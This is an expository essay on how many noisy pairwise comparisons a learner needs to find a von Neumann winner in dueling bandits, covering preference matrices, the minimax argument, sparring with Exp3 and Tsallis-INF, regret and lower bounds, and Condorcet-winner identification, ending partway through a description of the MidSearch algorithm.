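# How many comparisons it takes to learn a von Neumann winner

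## Duels, margins and the von Neumann winner

A von Neumann winner is a rule for picking from a set of options at random, with fixed probabilities, such that no single option beats the pick more than half the time. The idea comes from voting theory, where it is called a maximal lottery. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn made it better known in the 1980s. The newer name comes from machine learning. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) arrived at the same object in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* while studying how a program can learn from comparisons between two options when nobody can reliably score either one. It is also the target of Nash learning from human feedback, a family of methods that train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses.

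Comparisons require money or patience, so it matters how many a learner needs. The number depends on how close the contests are and, more than one might expect, on how we define finding the winner.

### Duels and margins

The learner has K options and starts without knowing how they compare. It can learn only by picking two and holding a duel, a comparison that reveals only which of the two won. Duels are noisy, so repeating one may produce a different winner. In web search, one of the first applications, the options are ways of ranking results, and the learner holds a duel by showing a user one page that mixes two rankings and observing how the user responds.

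A duel between a and b scores +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins. The margin P(a, b) is the expected score, which equals the probability that a wins minus the probability that b wins. If a wins 70% of the time, the margin is 0.4. If a wins 51% of the time, it is 0.02, and if a always wins, it is 1. A pair whose margin is close to zero is called a near-tie.

The table of all these margins is the preference matrix. Swapping the two options turns a win into a loss, so P(b, a) = −P(a, b), and every option has a margin of zero against itself. This makes the matrix antisymmetric, also called skew-symmetric. Dudík and colleagues assume almost nothing else about it. In particular, they do not assume that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c.

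Some of the original papers use a different scale, on which a pair's gap g is its win probability minus one half. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) use it in their survey of the field, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, as do Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*. A 70:30 split is a gap of 0.2, or a margin m of 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1. Because g is half of m, 1/g² equals 4/m², so switching scales changes only the constant factor in a bound on the number of duels that grows as 1/g². *REBEL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning from preferences, doubles the win probability and subtracts one, which gives the margin as defined above.

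### A cycle among three options

Suppose a hundred people rank three options, A, B and C. From best to worst, forty-nine rank them A, C, B, twenty-one rank them C, B, A, twenty-one rank them B, A, C, and nine rank them B, C, A. In a duel between two options, a person drawn at random from the hundred picks the one they prefer.

Seventy of the hundred people prefer A to C, seventy prefer C to B, and fifty-one prefer B to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Each person's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we combine the rankings. Each cell of the preference matrix below gives the row option's margin against the column option.

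| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.02 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.02 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **C** | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. This group has none, since each option loses to one of the others. If two of the people who rank the options B, A, C switch to A, B, C, then A leads B by 51 to 49 and the margins against C don't change. A is then the Condorcet winner, so a change by two people in a hundred is enough to determine whether one exists.

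A von Neumann winner exists in both cases. Formally it is a set of probabilities w(a), adding up to one, such that

Σₐ w(a) P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

If an option drawn from w duels any option b, its expected margin is at least zero. When there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner puts probability one on that option. The Condorcet winner beats every other option, so a mixture that put any probability on the others would have a negative expected margin against it.

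When three options form a cycle, each option's weight in the von Neumann winner is proportional to the size of the margin between the other two (Lu and Kijima, 2025, *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits*). In the table, the weights of A, B and C are therefore proportional to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.02. Dividing by their total, 0.82, gives weights of about 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024.

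B gets as much probability as A even though it loses to C by 70 to 30. C is the only option that beats B, and it makes up very little of the mixture. The mixture's expected margin is zero against every option. Against B, the A part loses about 0.01 and the C part wins it back. Against A, the B part wins about 0.01 and the C part loses it. Against C, the A part wins as much as the B part loses.

To test how often real preferences run in cycles, Dudík and colleagues used a public collection of 136 search-engine rankers (rules for ordering results) and a model that simulates the clicks of a user looking for general information on a broad topic. They drew random subsets of the rankers and found that the share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew. The options to which a von Neumann winner gives positive probability are its support, and several of the bounds on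 the number of duels depend on the support's size. Among more than a million sampled matrices, no winner's support had more than five options, fewer than 0.03% had five, and the vast majority had one or three. Because these are simulated clicks on one kind of option, the exact sizes are weak evidence about other settings.

The numbers are odd because of a theorem by Irving Kaplansky, which Lu and Kijima recall. By this theorem, a game of this kind can require all of its options only if it has an odd number of them. With two options, for example, the better one is the winner and the other is useless, unless they tie exactly.

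There are other ways to choose a winner when no Condorcet winner exists. The Copeland winner is the option with the most pairwise victories, and the Borda winner is the one with the best record against an opponent drawn at random. Dudík and colleagues constructed a matrix of five options in which the same option is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet another option beats it by 75 to 25. The von Neumann winner in that matrix mixes three other options and gives this one no probability. Adding exact copies of an option can also change the Copeland or Borda winner, whereas a von Neumann winner can divide the original's probability among the copies.

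### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

Treat the preference matrix as the payoff table of a game. Two players each choose a probability distribution over the options, w for the first player and u for the second. The first player receives the expected margin of w against u, written wᵀPu, and the second player loses the same amount. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every finite game of this sort, and it states that

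max over w of (min over u of wᵀPu) = min over u of (max over w of wᵀPu).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. The theorem states that the two sides are equal, and this common number is called the value of the game.

When both players use the same distribution w, the expected margin wᵀPw is zero, because the pair (a, b) contributes w(a)w(b)P(a, b) and the pair (b, a) contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. The second player can therefore hold the expected payoff to zero by copying the first player's distribution, so the value of the game is at most zero. The first player can likewise copy the second, so the value is also at least zero and must equal zero.

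A best w for the first player guarantees an expected margin of at least zero against every u, including every u that puts all its probability on a single option, so it is a von Neumann winner. Conversely, a w that loses to no single option also loses to no mixture of options, so every von Neumann winner is a best distribution for the first player. The essay *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games* uses the same copying trick to show that both players can play the same distribution in equilibrium.

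The argument assumes only antisymmetry and a finite list of options, and doesn't require transitivity. If the matrix is known, finding a winner is a routine linear program. The learning problem is hard because the margins are unknown and duels reveal them slowly.

A von Neumann winner need not be unique. Lu and Kijima give the example of Efron's dice, four six-sided dice whose faces are numbered so that each die beats the next with probability 2/3 and the last beats the first. One von Neumann winner plays the second and fourth dice with probability 1/2 each. Another plays the first and third with probability 3/7 each and the second with probability 1/7. Every blend of these two mixtures is also a von Neumann winner.

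Something similar happens among A, B and C if A and B tie exactly. Every mixture from A alone to an even split between A and B is then a winner. If A beats B slightly, the unique winner is A, but if B beats A slightly, the winner is close to the even split. A tiny change in this one margin can therefore move the winner from one end of the range nearly to the other.

### Three goals for a learner

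A learner that holds finitely many noisy duels never knows the margins exactly. Researchers have used three different standards for what it should output, and these differ greatly in how many duels they require when there is a near-tie.

The learner outputs an **epsilon-approximate winner**, a mixture that no option beats by an expected margin of more than a tolerance ε (epsilon). In symbols, Σₐ w(a) P(a, b) ≥ −ε for every b, so the mixture beats each option with probability at least 1/2 − ε/2. Because the duels are noisy, the learner may fail with a small probability δ (delta).

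In the earlier table, where B leads A by 0.02, the exact winner is a mixture of all three options. But A alone is a 0.02-approximate winner, since B beats it by 0.02 and C does not beat it. If A instead leads B by 0.02 and the learner mistakenly outputs the mixture (0.488, 0.488, 0.024), only A beats that mixture, and by slightly less than 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.02, both A and the mixture are therefore acceptable answers, whichever of A and B leads.

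**Exact identification.** The learner must name the true winner with an error probability of at most δ. Saad and colleagues define this task for the Condorcet winner. The learner chooses each pair based on earlier results, decides when to stop, and then names an option. Its performance is measured by the number of duels it has held by then.

The weights of a mixture are real numbers that depend on the unknown margins, so no finite run of wins and losses can determine a weight like 0.488 exactly. A learner can still hope to identify the support exactly. In the example, it has to answer either "A" or "A, B and C", and a nearly correct answer counts as wrong.

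**Low regret.** Approximation and identification both treat the duels as pure research. But if the duels take place on real users, every bad option in a duel is a bad experience for someone, and the learner may want to do well while it is still finding out. Suppose that in round t it plays options aₜ and bₜ. Dudík and colleagues define its regret after T rounds as

max over a of ½ Σₜ [P(a, aₜ) + P(a, bₜ)].

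The learner's regret is the total margin by which the best single fixed option, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the options the learner played, averaging over the two options in each duel. The definition also covers policies, whose choice may depend on a context, and margins that change from round to round. If B leads A by 0.02 and the learner plays A against itself a thousand times, its regret is 20. A thousand duels between A and C give a regret of 200. If regret grows more slowly than the number of duels, T, the average margin by which any fixed option would have beaten the learner's choices shrinks towards zero.

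Older definitions of regret measure how far the played options fall short of a best option. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list the usual variants. One averages the shortfall of the two options in a duel, "strong" regret uses the worse option's shortfall, and "weak" regret uses the better option's. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) still defines regret relative to a best option, with a binary value in each round: weak regret is zero whenever the Condorcet winner takes part in the duel, and strong regret is zero only when it faces itself.

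All of that assumes a Condorcet winner. In *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits*, Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016) instead measure regret against the von Neumann winner and assume only that it is unique. The definition of Dudík and colleagues requires neither a Condorcet winner nor a unique von Neumann winner. When a Condorcet winner exists, their definition agrees with the traditional averaged version up to a constant factor.

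### What one margin costs

All of these goals rest on estimating margins, so the basic unit of cost is the number of duels it takes to estimate one of them. The natural estimate is the average score over n duels of the same pair. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lu and Kijima state for outcomes on this scale, says that the average misses the true margin by c or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nc²/2). Set that expression equal to δ, solve for n, and the result is

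n = 2 ln(2/δ) / c².

This many duels also settle which option is ahead, provided the true margin is at least c in size, because an average that is off by less than c then has the correct sign. With δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.4 takes about 46 duels, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 18,400, so making the margin 20 times smaller requires 400 times as many duels. If the two options tie exactly, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, no finite number of duels can decide which is better.

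The formula is conservative. For an accuracy of 0.02, the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 comparisons, roughly half as many, though it also scales as 1/c². The formula assumes that n is fixed in advance, so a learner that keeps checking the score and stops once the result looks clear needs more comparisons to allow for the extra chances of error. The formula also covers only one pair at a time. Getting all three margins among A, B and C right together with probability 95% requires replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(6/δ), which adds about 30% to the count for each pair. These corrections are small compared with a factor of four hundred.

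To identify the von Neumann winner exactly, a learner must resolve the near-tie between A and B. The winner is either A alone or a mixture of all three options, depending on which of A and B is ahead. Duels with C don't help, because C's margins are the same in both cases. Shrinking the margin between A and B from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the number of comparisons needed from 18,400 to about 1.84 million.

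The number of duels needed to find an approximate winner depends on the tolerance, ε. A learner that already knew that neither A nor B leads the other by more than 0.02 could output A without any duels between them. Without that knowledge, it has to check that B's lead is not large, but the precision it needs depends on ε and stays the same if the true margin shrinks to 0.002 or zero. When the margin and the tolerance are both 0.02, finding an exact winner takes about the same order of duels as finding an approximate one. Finding an approximate winner takes fewer duels when the margin is much smaller than the tolerance.

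Regret differs again because it weights duels unequally. Each duel between A and B adds only 0.01 regret, whichever of them is better, so 18,400 duels add about 184. The 46 duels that separate A from C add 0.2 each, or about 9 in total. Resolving the near-tie therefore takes 400 times as many duels as separating A from C, but adds only 20 times as much regret. A learner with only a thousand rounds left has little reason to resolve it, because playing A throughout adds at most 20.

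## Approximate winners and regret from two learners playing each other

The simplest way to find an ε-approximate winner is to estimate every margin to within ε and then solve the game that the estimates define.

### Estimating every pair

K options form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The learner duels each pair n times, writes down the average score as P̂(a, b), and sets P̂(b, a) = −P̂(a, b). The estimated matrix is then antisymmetric too, so it has a von Neumann winner of its own, ŵ, which a linear program can find. If every estimate is within ε of the true margin, then for every option b

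Σₐ ŵ(a) P(a, b) ≥ Σₐ ŵ(a) P̂(a, b) − ε ≥ −ε.

The first inequality holds because each error is at most ε, so their weighted average is too. The second holds because no option beats ŵ in the estimated game. So ŵ is an ε-approximate winner of the true game.

Dudík and colleagues prove a similar lemma, but their estimated matrix need not be antisymmetric, so estimates accurate to ε guarantee only a 2ε-approximate winner. Using each duel to estimate both entries of the pair makes the matrix antisymmetric and avoids the factor of two. Because the number of duels grows as the inverse square of the accuracy, this reduces it by three quarters.

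To get all the pairs right together, the learner divides its permitted error probability δ equally among them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives n = 2 ln(K(K − 1)/δ)/ε² duels for each pair, and the total is

K(K − 1) ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / ε²,

which is of order K² log(K/δ)/ε². For the options A, B and C, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 24,000 duels per pair and 72,000 in all. For a hundred options and a looser tolerance of 0.1, it's about 2,440 per pair and 12 million in all. The true margins don't appear in the formula, so a near-tie costs no more than any other pair.

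A practical advantage of the method is that the learner can schedule every duel in advance. Dudík and colleagues point out that large industrial systems often lack the infrastructure to change what they test as results come in. But the method uses most of its duels to measure, at full precision, pairs of options that may have zero probability in the winner.

Estimating first and then playing ŵ also does badly on regret. Suppose the learner spends m duels on estimation and plays ŵ for the rest of T rounds. The estimation can add regret of order m. Ignoring logarithms, the remaining error in ŵ adds about K/√m per round, or KT/√m in total. The two terms balance when m is about (KT)^(2/3), so regret grows as T^(2/3). A learner that adjusts its choices as it goes can reduce this to √T.

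### Sparring

Nir Ailon, Zohar Karnin and Thorsten Joachims proposed such a method, called sparring, in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014). It builds on an older problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner picks one option per round and sees only that option's reward. Sparring uses two bandit learners, a left one and a right one, and repeats four steps:

1. The left learner draws an option aₜ from its current mixture.
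2. The right learner draws an option bₜ from its own mixture, without seeing aₜ.
3. The two options duel.
4. The left learner receives the outcome, +1 or −1, as its reward, and the right learner receives the same number with the opposite sign.

Each learner then updates its mixture as if it were facing an ordinary bandit problem. It needn't know that there is an opponent.

Ailon and his co-authors proposed sparring as a heuristic. It performed extremely well in their experiments, but they could not prove a bound that explained why. They only remarked that a guarantee is easy when an adversary sets the rewards. Dudík and colleagues later wrote out a proof along those lines for learners that choose among policies, which includes a fixed list of options as a special case.

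The choice of bandit learner matters because the reward of an option keeps changing. Suppose the left learner favours A. The right learner then does slightly better with B, which beats A by 51 to 49. Once the right learner favours B, the left learner gains by switching to C, and the right learner can answer C with A. A method that assumes each option has a fixed average reward can perform badly here, so sparring needs one whose guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards.

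Exp3 is the standard example. It keeps a running total of credit for each option and plays option i with probability proportional to exp(η × credit of i), where η is a small step size. It receives only the reward of the option it played, so it divides that reward by the probability of playing that option. If it played A with probability 1/4, for example, it would record one win as four. Options it didn't play get no credit in that round. Averaged over the learner's random draws, the credit each option gets in a round equals the reward it would have earned if played.

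A bandit learner's own regret is how much more the best fixed option would have scored against the same opponents. For K options over T rounds, Exp3 has expected regret of order √(KT log K). *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) reviews this bound and its variants.

### From low regret to an approximate winner

Suppose each of the two learners has regret of at most R. For the left learner, this means that for every option a

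Σₜ P(a, bₜ) − Σₜ P(aₜ, bₜ) ≤ R.

For the right learner, whose opponents are the options aₜ, it means that

Σₜ P(a, aₜ) − Σₜ P(bₜ, aₜ) ≤ R.

Now add the two lines. By antisymmetry P(bₜ, aₜ) = −P(aₜ, bₜ), so the terms for the duels that took place cancel, leaving

½ Σₜ [P(a, aₜ) + P(a, bₜ)] ≤ R for every option a.

The left side, maximized over a, is the duelling learner's regret as defined earlier. Two bandit learners with regret R therefore make a duelling learner with regret at most R.

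The same inequality also gives an approximate winner. Let w̄ be the mixture that gives each option a probability equal to its share of the 2T places in the T duels. The expected margin of a against w̄ equals the left side of the inequality divided by T. No option therefore beats w̄ by more than R/T, so w̄ is an (R/T)-approximate winner. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states the corresponding identity for any zero-sum game. The two sides may have different options in such a game, so one has to average each side's play separately.

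With R of order √(KT log K), the error R/T is of order √(K log K/T). Setting this equal to ε gives

T of order K log K / ε².

The argument doesn't depend on the size of any margin, so it holds even if some options tie exactly, there are many winners, or the preferences run in cycles. Sparring reduces the number of comparisons from a factor of K², for estimating every pair, to a factor of K, because each learner only has to find out how its K options do against the opponent it faces.

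The learners' average play approximates the winner, but their final mixtures may not, because they can keep cycling while the average converges. Guarantees for the current mixture are much weaker. For general zero-sum games with this kind of feedback, Ito and colleagues cite a rate of about T^(−1/6) for a different algorithm, so the number of duels grows as 1/ε⁶.

The Exp3 bound is on expected regret, so it covers a mixture averaged over all possible runs. A single run can do worse, because dividing by small probabilities makes the credits erratic. The variant Exp3.P corrects for this by adding a bias to the credits. Hilgendorf reports that its regret is at most 5.15 √(KT ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound doubles for rewards between −1 and 1.

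The table uses these constants to compare the two methods roughly. It gives the number of duels that guarantees a 0.1-approximate winner with 95% probability. The sparring figures assign half of the error probability to each learner and omit a smaller term for the noise in the duels.

| Options | Estimating every pair | Sparring with Exp3.P |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67,000 | 640,000 |
| 100 | 12 million | 8.8 million |
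| 1,000 | 1.7 billion | 110 million |

Sparring has the better guarantee only above about 75 options. With ten options, its proven upper bound on the number of duels is nearly ten times the bound for estimating every pair. Sparring may well need far fewer duels in practice, but the slower growth of its bound is no reason to prefer it for a short list of options.

### Why the number of duels must grow as K/ε²

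To see whether a better method could use far fewer comparisons, suppose that all K options tie, except that one hidden option h beats each of the others by a margin of 2ε. Then h beats a mixture w by 2ε(1 − w(h)), where w(h) is the probability that w gives to h. This margin is at most ε only if w(h) is at least one half, so the learner has to find h to produce an ε-approximate winner.

To see how many duels that takes, we can run the learner for T duels on a matrix in which all K options tie. The T duels have 2T places, so the options average 2T/K appearances each, and fewer than a third of them can have an expected number of appearances above 6T/K. The probabilities in the learner's output add up to one, so fewer than a third of the options can have an expected probability above 3/K. At least one option therefore has at most 6T/K expected appearances and an expected probability of at most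 3/K.

Now make that option the hidden one. Only the duels in which it appears are affected, and its chance of winning each of them rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε. The standard measure of how much one such duel helps to tell the two cases apart is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is about 2ε² when ε is small. An inequality due to Pinsker converts the total divergence into a limit on how far the learner's average output can move. The probability it gives to the hidden option can rise by at most about

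√(½ × 6T/K × 2ε²) = ε √(6T/K).

But a learner that succeeds with probability 1 − δ must give the hidden option at least (1 − δ)/2 on average. It started from no more than 3/K, so

T ≥ (K/6ε²) × ((1 − δ)/2 − 3/K)².

For more than a handful of options, this is a constant times K/ε².

The constant is small, so with a hundred options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires only about 330 duels, while the Exp3.P bound guarantees that 8.8 million are enough. The argument establishes how the number of duels needed grows with K and ε, but leaves a wide range for the number itself.

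Ito and colleagues state the same limit for zero-sum games in general. They write that with m options on one side and n on the other, no method can improve on a worst-case error of order √((m + n)/T), and they credit Klein and Young (1999). With K options on each side, that again means K/ε² rounds. The hidden option shows that the limit also holds for antisymmetric matrices, since its own matrix is antisymmetric. The general result alone would not show this, because a special class of games can be easier.

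Sparring with Exp3 therefore uses a factor of log K more duels than the lower bound requires. Replacing Exp3 with Tsallis-INF, which Ito and colleagues use for both players, removes this factor. Tsallis-INF has expected regret of order √(KT) against any opponent, so sparring with it needs order K/ε² duels. This guarantee is again for the mixture averaged over runs. The lower bound also applies to that average, so the two bounds match up to a constant.

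The hidden option also gives a lower bound on regret. If its margin over the others is about √(K/T), a learner can't reliably find it within T rounds. The learner then loses a margin of that order in a constant fraction of the rounds, for a total regret of order √(KT). So no learner can guarantee regret below this order for every preference matrix. But the margins in this argument shrink as T grows, so a learner may be able to do better on a single fixed matrix.

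### SPAR2 and small supports

Balsubramani and colleagues gave the first such bound for the general problem. If the von Neumann winner is unique and has s options in its support, their algorithm SPAR2 has regret of order √(sT), up to logarithmic factors, plus a constant C(P) that depends on the preference matrix but not on T. With K = 100 and s = 3, √s is nearly six times smaller than √K. Such small supports seem common at least in the simulated search data of Dudík and colleagues, where most had one or three options.

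SPAR2 combines elimination with sparring. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, two copies of Exp3 spar over the remaining options while the algorithm uses the duel results to improve its estimate of the preference matrix, keeping confidence bounds around each entry. When the bounds show that an option can't belong to the winner's support, the algorithm drops it from both copies. Eventually the learners spar over only the s options in the support instead of all K. With more than one winner, as with Efron's dice, an option may belong to one winner's support but not another's, so there is no single set to narrow the options down to.

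The constant covers the time spent on options that later drop out, and it depends on the margins. In the version of the example where A leads B by 0.02, the winner is A alone. The algorithm soon learns that A beats C, but B and C would both belong to the support if B beat A, so it can't safely drop either of them, or benefit from the small support, until it has determined that A beats B.

So a near-tie can delay the removal of an option that isn't part of it. When T is small compared with the number of duels needed to settle the near-ties, C(P) may be the larger part of the bound, in which case the older √(KT) guarantee is more useful.

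### Tsallis-INF

Ito and colleagues obtain a similar result without any explicit elimination, and without assuming a unique winner. In their version of sparring both learners run Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that Zimmert and Seldin published in 2021. Like Exp3, it estimates the total loss of each option by dividing what it observes by the probability of having played the option. It then chooses the mixture x that minimises

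(estimated total loss of x) − (2/ηₜ) Σᵢ √x(i), with ηₜ = 1/(2√t).

The square roots favor spreading probability across the options and penalize letting any option's probability fall to zero. An option's probability falls only as the inverse square of its cumulative loss, rather than exponentially as in Exp3, so the algorithm keeps testing weak options, but less and less often.

The regret of each learner is then at most of order

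c₁ log T + √(c₂T),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. For a preference matrix they have a simple form. Take a von Neumann winner w with the largest possible support, and let s be the number of options in it. For an option i outside the support, let Δ(i) = Σₐ w(a) P(a, i), the expected margin by which the winner beats i. Then

c₁ = 2 Σ 1/Δ(i), summed over the options outside the support, and c₂ = 2(s − 1).

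(The factors of 2 arise because both players have the same options and the same equilibrium. The theorem has a slightly finer logarithm, which makes no difference here.)

When the winner is a single option, s = 1 and c₂ is zero. The reason lies in a short argument that compares two bounds on the same regret. Let xₜ(i) be the probability that the left learner gives option i in round t. A known property of Tsallis-INF is that the learner's regret is at most

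C Σₜ Σᵢ √(xₜ(i)/t),

where C is a constant and the inner sum leaves out one option of our choice. The same holds for the right learner. Call the total of the two upper bounds U.

The learners' combined regret also has a lower bound. Whenever a learner plays option i instead of the winner, it gives up Δ(i) against an opponent who plays the winner. Adding this up for both learners gives a total G, in which option i contributes Δ(i)xₜ(i) for the left learner in round t. The combined regret S lies between G and U, so S = 2S − S ≤ 2U − G. In this last expression, each option contributes

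2C √(xₜ(i)/t) − Δ(i) xₜ(i)

per learner and round. Whatever the value of xₜ(i), this is at most C²/(tΔ(i)). The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so the option contributes at most about C² ln T/Δ(i) for each learner.

If the winner is a single option, we leave that option out of the sum. If that winner is also unique, all the other options have Δ(i) > 0, and the bound grows as log T. If the winner mixes s options, we can still leave out only one. Each of the other s − 1 does as well against the winner as the winner does against itself, so Δ(i) = 0 and we have nothing to subtract. The square roots of their probabilities add up to at most √(s − 1) in any round, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T, which gives the term of order √((s − 1)T).

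In the example, the sign of the small margin between A and B determines which case applies. If A leads B by 0.02, the winner is A, c₂ is zero, and c₁ is 2 × (1/0.02 + 1/0.4) = 105, of which the near-tie accounts for 100. If B leads A by 0.02, all three options are in the support, c₁ is zero, and c₂ is 4. The regret bound is logarithmic in the first case and of order √T in the second. The learner needs thousands of duels between A and B to tell the two cases apart, so the difference matters only in the long run. Shrinking A's lead to 0.002 raises c₁ to about 1,000. But the √(KT) guarantee for Tsallis-INF always holds, so a near-tie can't push the regret above that order.

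When the equilibrium is a single option, the logarithmic bound is close to the best possible. Ito and colleagues prove that for any set of gaps there is a game on which every algorithm with reasonable regret on other games has regret of at least order c₁ log T. They note that the same limit for preference matrices follows from 2015 work by Komiyama and co-authors.

They also prove an alternative bound, whose √T term is small if the equilibrium puts nearly all its probability on one option, even if others are in the support. The bound's logarithmic term contains 1/c, where c measures how quickly a pair of mixtures becomes beatable as it moves away from equilibrium. A near-tie makes c small. For example, when A leads B by 0.02, the mixture (0.488, 0.488, 0.024) is far from the true winner, A, but loses to A by less than 0.02, so 1/c is at least 50.

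To test this alternative bound, Ito and colleagues built a two-by-two game in which one player chooses between two options with probabilities 1 − 3z and 3z at equilibrium. They set z = T^(−1/3), for which the theory predicts regret of about T^(1/3). Over 512 trials for each horizon, regret grew at close to that rate. The game is not a preference matrix, and it changes with the horizon, so the experiment doesn't show that regret on a fixed mixed game can grow more slowly than √T.

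### Is √T unavoidable when the winner is a mixture?

Ito and colleagues state that no algorithm can beat √T regret in the worst case. The worst case includes matrices like the one with the hidden option, where the winner is a single option and the margins are tiny. Their lower bound for individual games, of order c₁ log T, is for equilibria with a single option. Neither result shows whether √T regret is unavoidable when the winner is a mixture and the margins are large and fixed.

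No single preference matrix can force high regret on every learner. Suppose three options form a cycle with all margins equal to 0.4. The von Neumann winner puts probability 1/3 on each option, and a learner built to play the three in strict rotation has almost no regret on that matrix, however long it runs. This learner has learned nothing and would do badly on most other matrices.

A learner that also has to cope with slightly different matrices can't avoid regret of order √T. Suppose two matrices differ only in one of the three margins, which is 0.4 + η in one and 0.4 − η in the other. The winner's weight on the option outside that pair is proportional to the margin, so this weight differs by about 1.1η between the matrices. Telling the matrices apart takes on the order of 1/η² duels. If η is a small enough multiple of 1/√T, T rounds are too few for that, and the learner plays the options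 in nearly the same proportions on both matrices. On at least one matrix those proportions are wrong by order η, so some option beats the learner's average play by a margin of order η. Over T rounds this adds up to regret of order ηT, which is of order √T.

All the margins here stay close to 0.4, so near-ties do not explain the larger regret. It arises because a small change to the matrix shifts the weights of a mixture, and the learner has to track them. When one option beats all the others by clear margins, a small change does not affect the winner, so logarithmic regret is possible.

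Some work on matrix games avoids the √T limit by using a different notion of regret. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, distinguish external regret, which compares the players with their best fixed options in hindsight, from Nash regret, which compares the payoff received with the value of the game. Ito and colleagues name Maiti and co-authors (2023) among those who changed the notion of regret in this way. Nash regret makes sense for a player who controls one side and wants to earn at least the value of the game.

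Nash regret is of little use for duels, where the learner chooses both options. The value of a preference game is zero, and so is the expected margin of any option against itself. A learner that always plays C against C therefore has zero Nash regret, although A beats C by 70 to 30. Its regret is 0.4 in every round under the definition that Dudík and colleagues use. A logarithmic bound on Nash regret therefore doesn't carry over to finding a von Neumann winner.

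The existing results of this kind are also narrow. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis report that an earlier game-dependent analysis covers only two-by-two games, and with two options, a single option is always a von Neumann winner. Their own algorithms look for equilibria with a single option on each side. For the better algorithms, which drop pairs of options that can't be close to equilibrium, they report regret of order log(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ is a gap between the equilibrium and the alternatives.

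### What the game-dependent bounds save

Dividing the regret by T turns these bounds into a number of duels, as before. For Tsallis-INF, the average play is an ε-approximate winner, averaged over runs, once T reaches the order of

c₂/ε² + (c₁/ε) log T.

For a winner that mixes three out of a hundred options, c₂ is 4, where the general bound has K = 100. The other 97 options affect the total only through the c₁ term, which grows as 1/ε. If the winner beats them clearly, the total is well below K/ε² when ε is small, but the logarithm and the constants can cancel that reduction when ε is large.

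For a single winner the 1/ε² term disappears. This is consistent with the lower bound, because every gap in the matrix with the hidden option is 2ε, so c₁ is (K − 1)/ε and c₁/ε is again of order K/ε². The saving depends on gaps that are wide compared with the tolerance.

The constants c₁ and c₂ are not known in advance, since both depend on the matrix being learned. Tsallis-INF doesn't need their values, and its regret is lower on easier matrices without any tuning. But guaranteeing a tolerance ε before the run starts, with no information about the margins, still requires a budget of K/ε² comparisons.

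## Exact identification when one option beats all others

When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the von Neumann winner, so a learner can identify a single option exactly. The learner can prove its answer directly by showing that the option beats every rival. If it may assume that a Condorcet winner exists, it can instead show that each rival loses to at least one other option, which leaves only one candidate. The direct proof always takes many comparisons when the winner and a rival are nearly tied, but elimination can sometimes avoid those comparisons by showing that the rival loses to a different option.

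### Showing that the winner beats everyone

Checking that the winner a* leads a rival b takes a number of duels proportional to log(1/δ)/P(a*, b)². Adding this up over the rivals gives the classical cost of identification:

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/P(a*, b)², summed over every b other than a*.

In the version of the example where A leads B by 0.02 and C by 0.4, the sum is 2,500 + 6.25, or about 2,506, and almost all of it comes from the near-tie between A and B.

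The formula covers the cost of checking the winner, but the learner doesn't know at the outset which option to check. Checking all K options this way would mean testing every pair again. A learner could also run a low-regret method until the winner stands out, which costs about

log(1/δ) × (1/smallest lead) × Σ 1/P(a*, b),

so a single near-tie raises the cost of every rival. If the winner leads one rival by 0.02 and 98 others by 0.4, the classical sum is about 3,100, while the corresponding figure here is 14,750. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, describe this as the best earlier bound without strong assumptions about the preferences. Their own algorithm attains the classical sum for any matrix with a Condorcet winner, up to logarithmic factors.

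The core of the algorithm is a routine called MidSearch. It starts with a guess H at the classical sum (without the logarithm) and keeps two lists, one of candidates and one of opponents, each of which initially contains all K options. Suppose r candidates remain and the list of opponents is no longer than that. MidSearch then takes four steps:

1. For each opponent, it estimates how a middling candidate does against it, using a random sample of candidates whose size doesn't grow with K.
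2. It picks the toughest opponent, against which the middling candidate does worst.
3. It makes every remaining candidate duel that opponent about H/r times, ignoring logarithms.
4. It drops the half of the candidates that did worst.

When the list of opponents is the longer one, the roles are reversed.

The winner survives because it doesn't lose to any opponent, whereas at least half of the candidates clearly lose to the toughest one. At most r/4 of the r candidates can trail the winner by less than √(r/(4H)), since otherwise their terms alone would add up to more than H. The winner is itself one of the opponents, and a middling candidate loses to it by at least that much, so the toughest opponent must be about as hard to beat. Telling a margin of this size from zero takes about H/r duels per candidate, or H for all of them. There are only about 2 log₂ K rounds, and the near-tied rivals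 don't have to be separated until the end, when few candidates remain.

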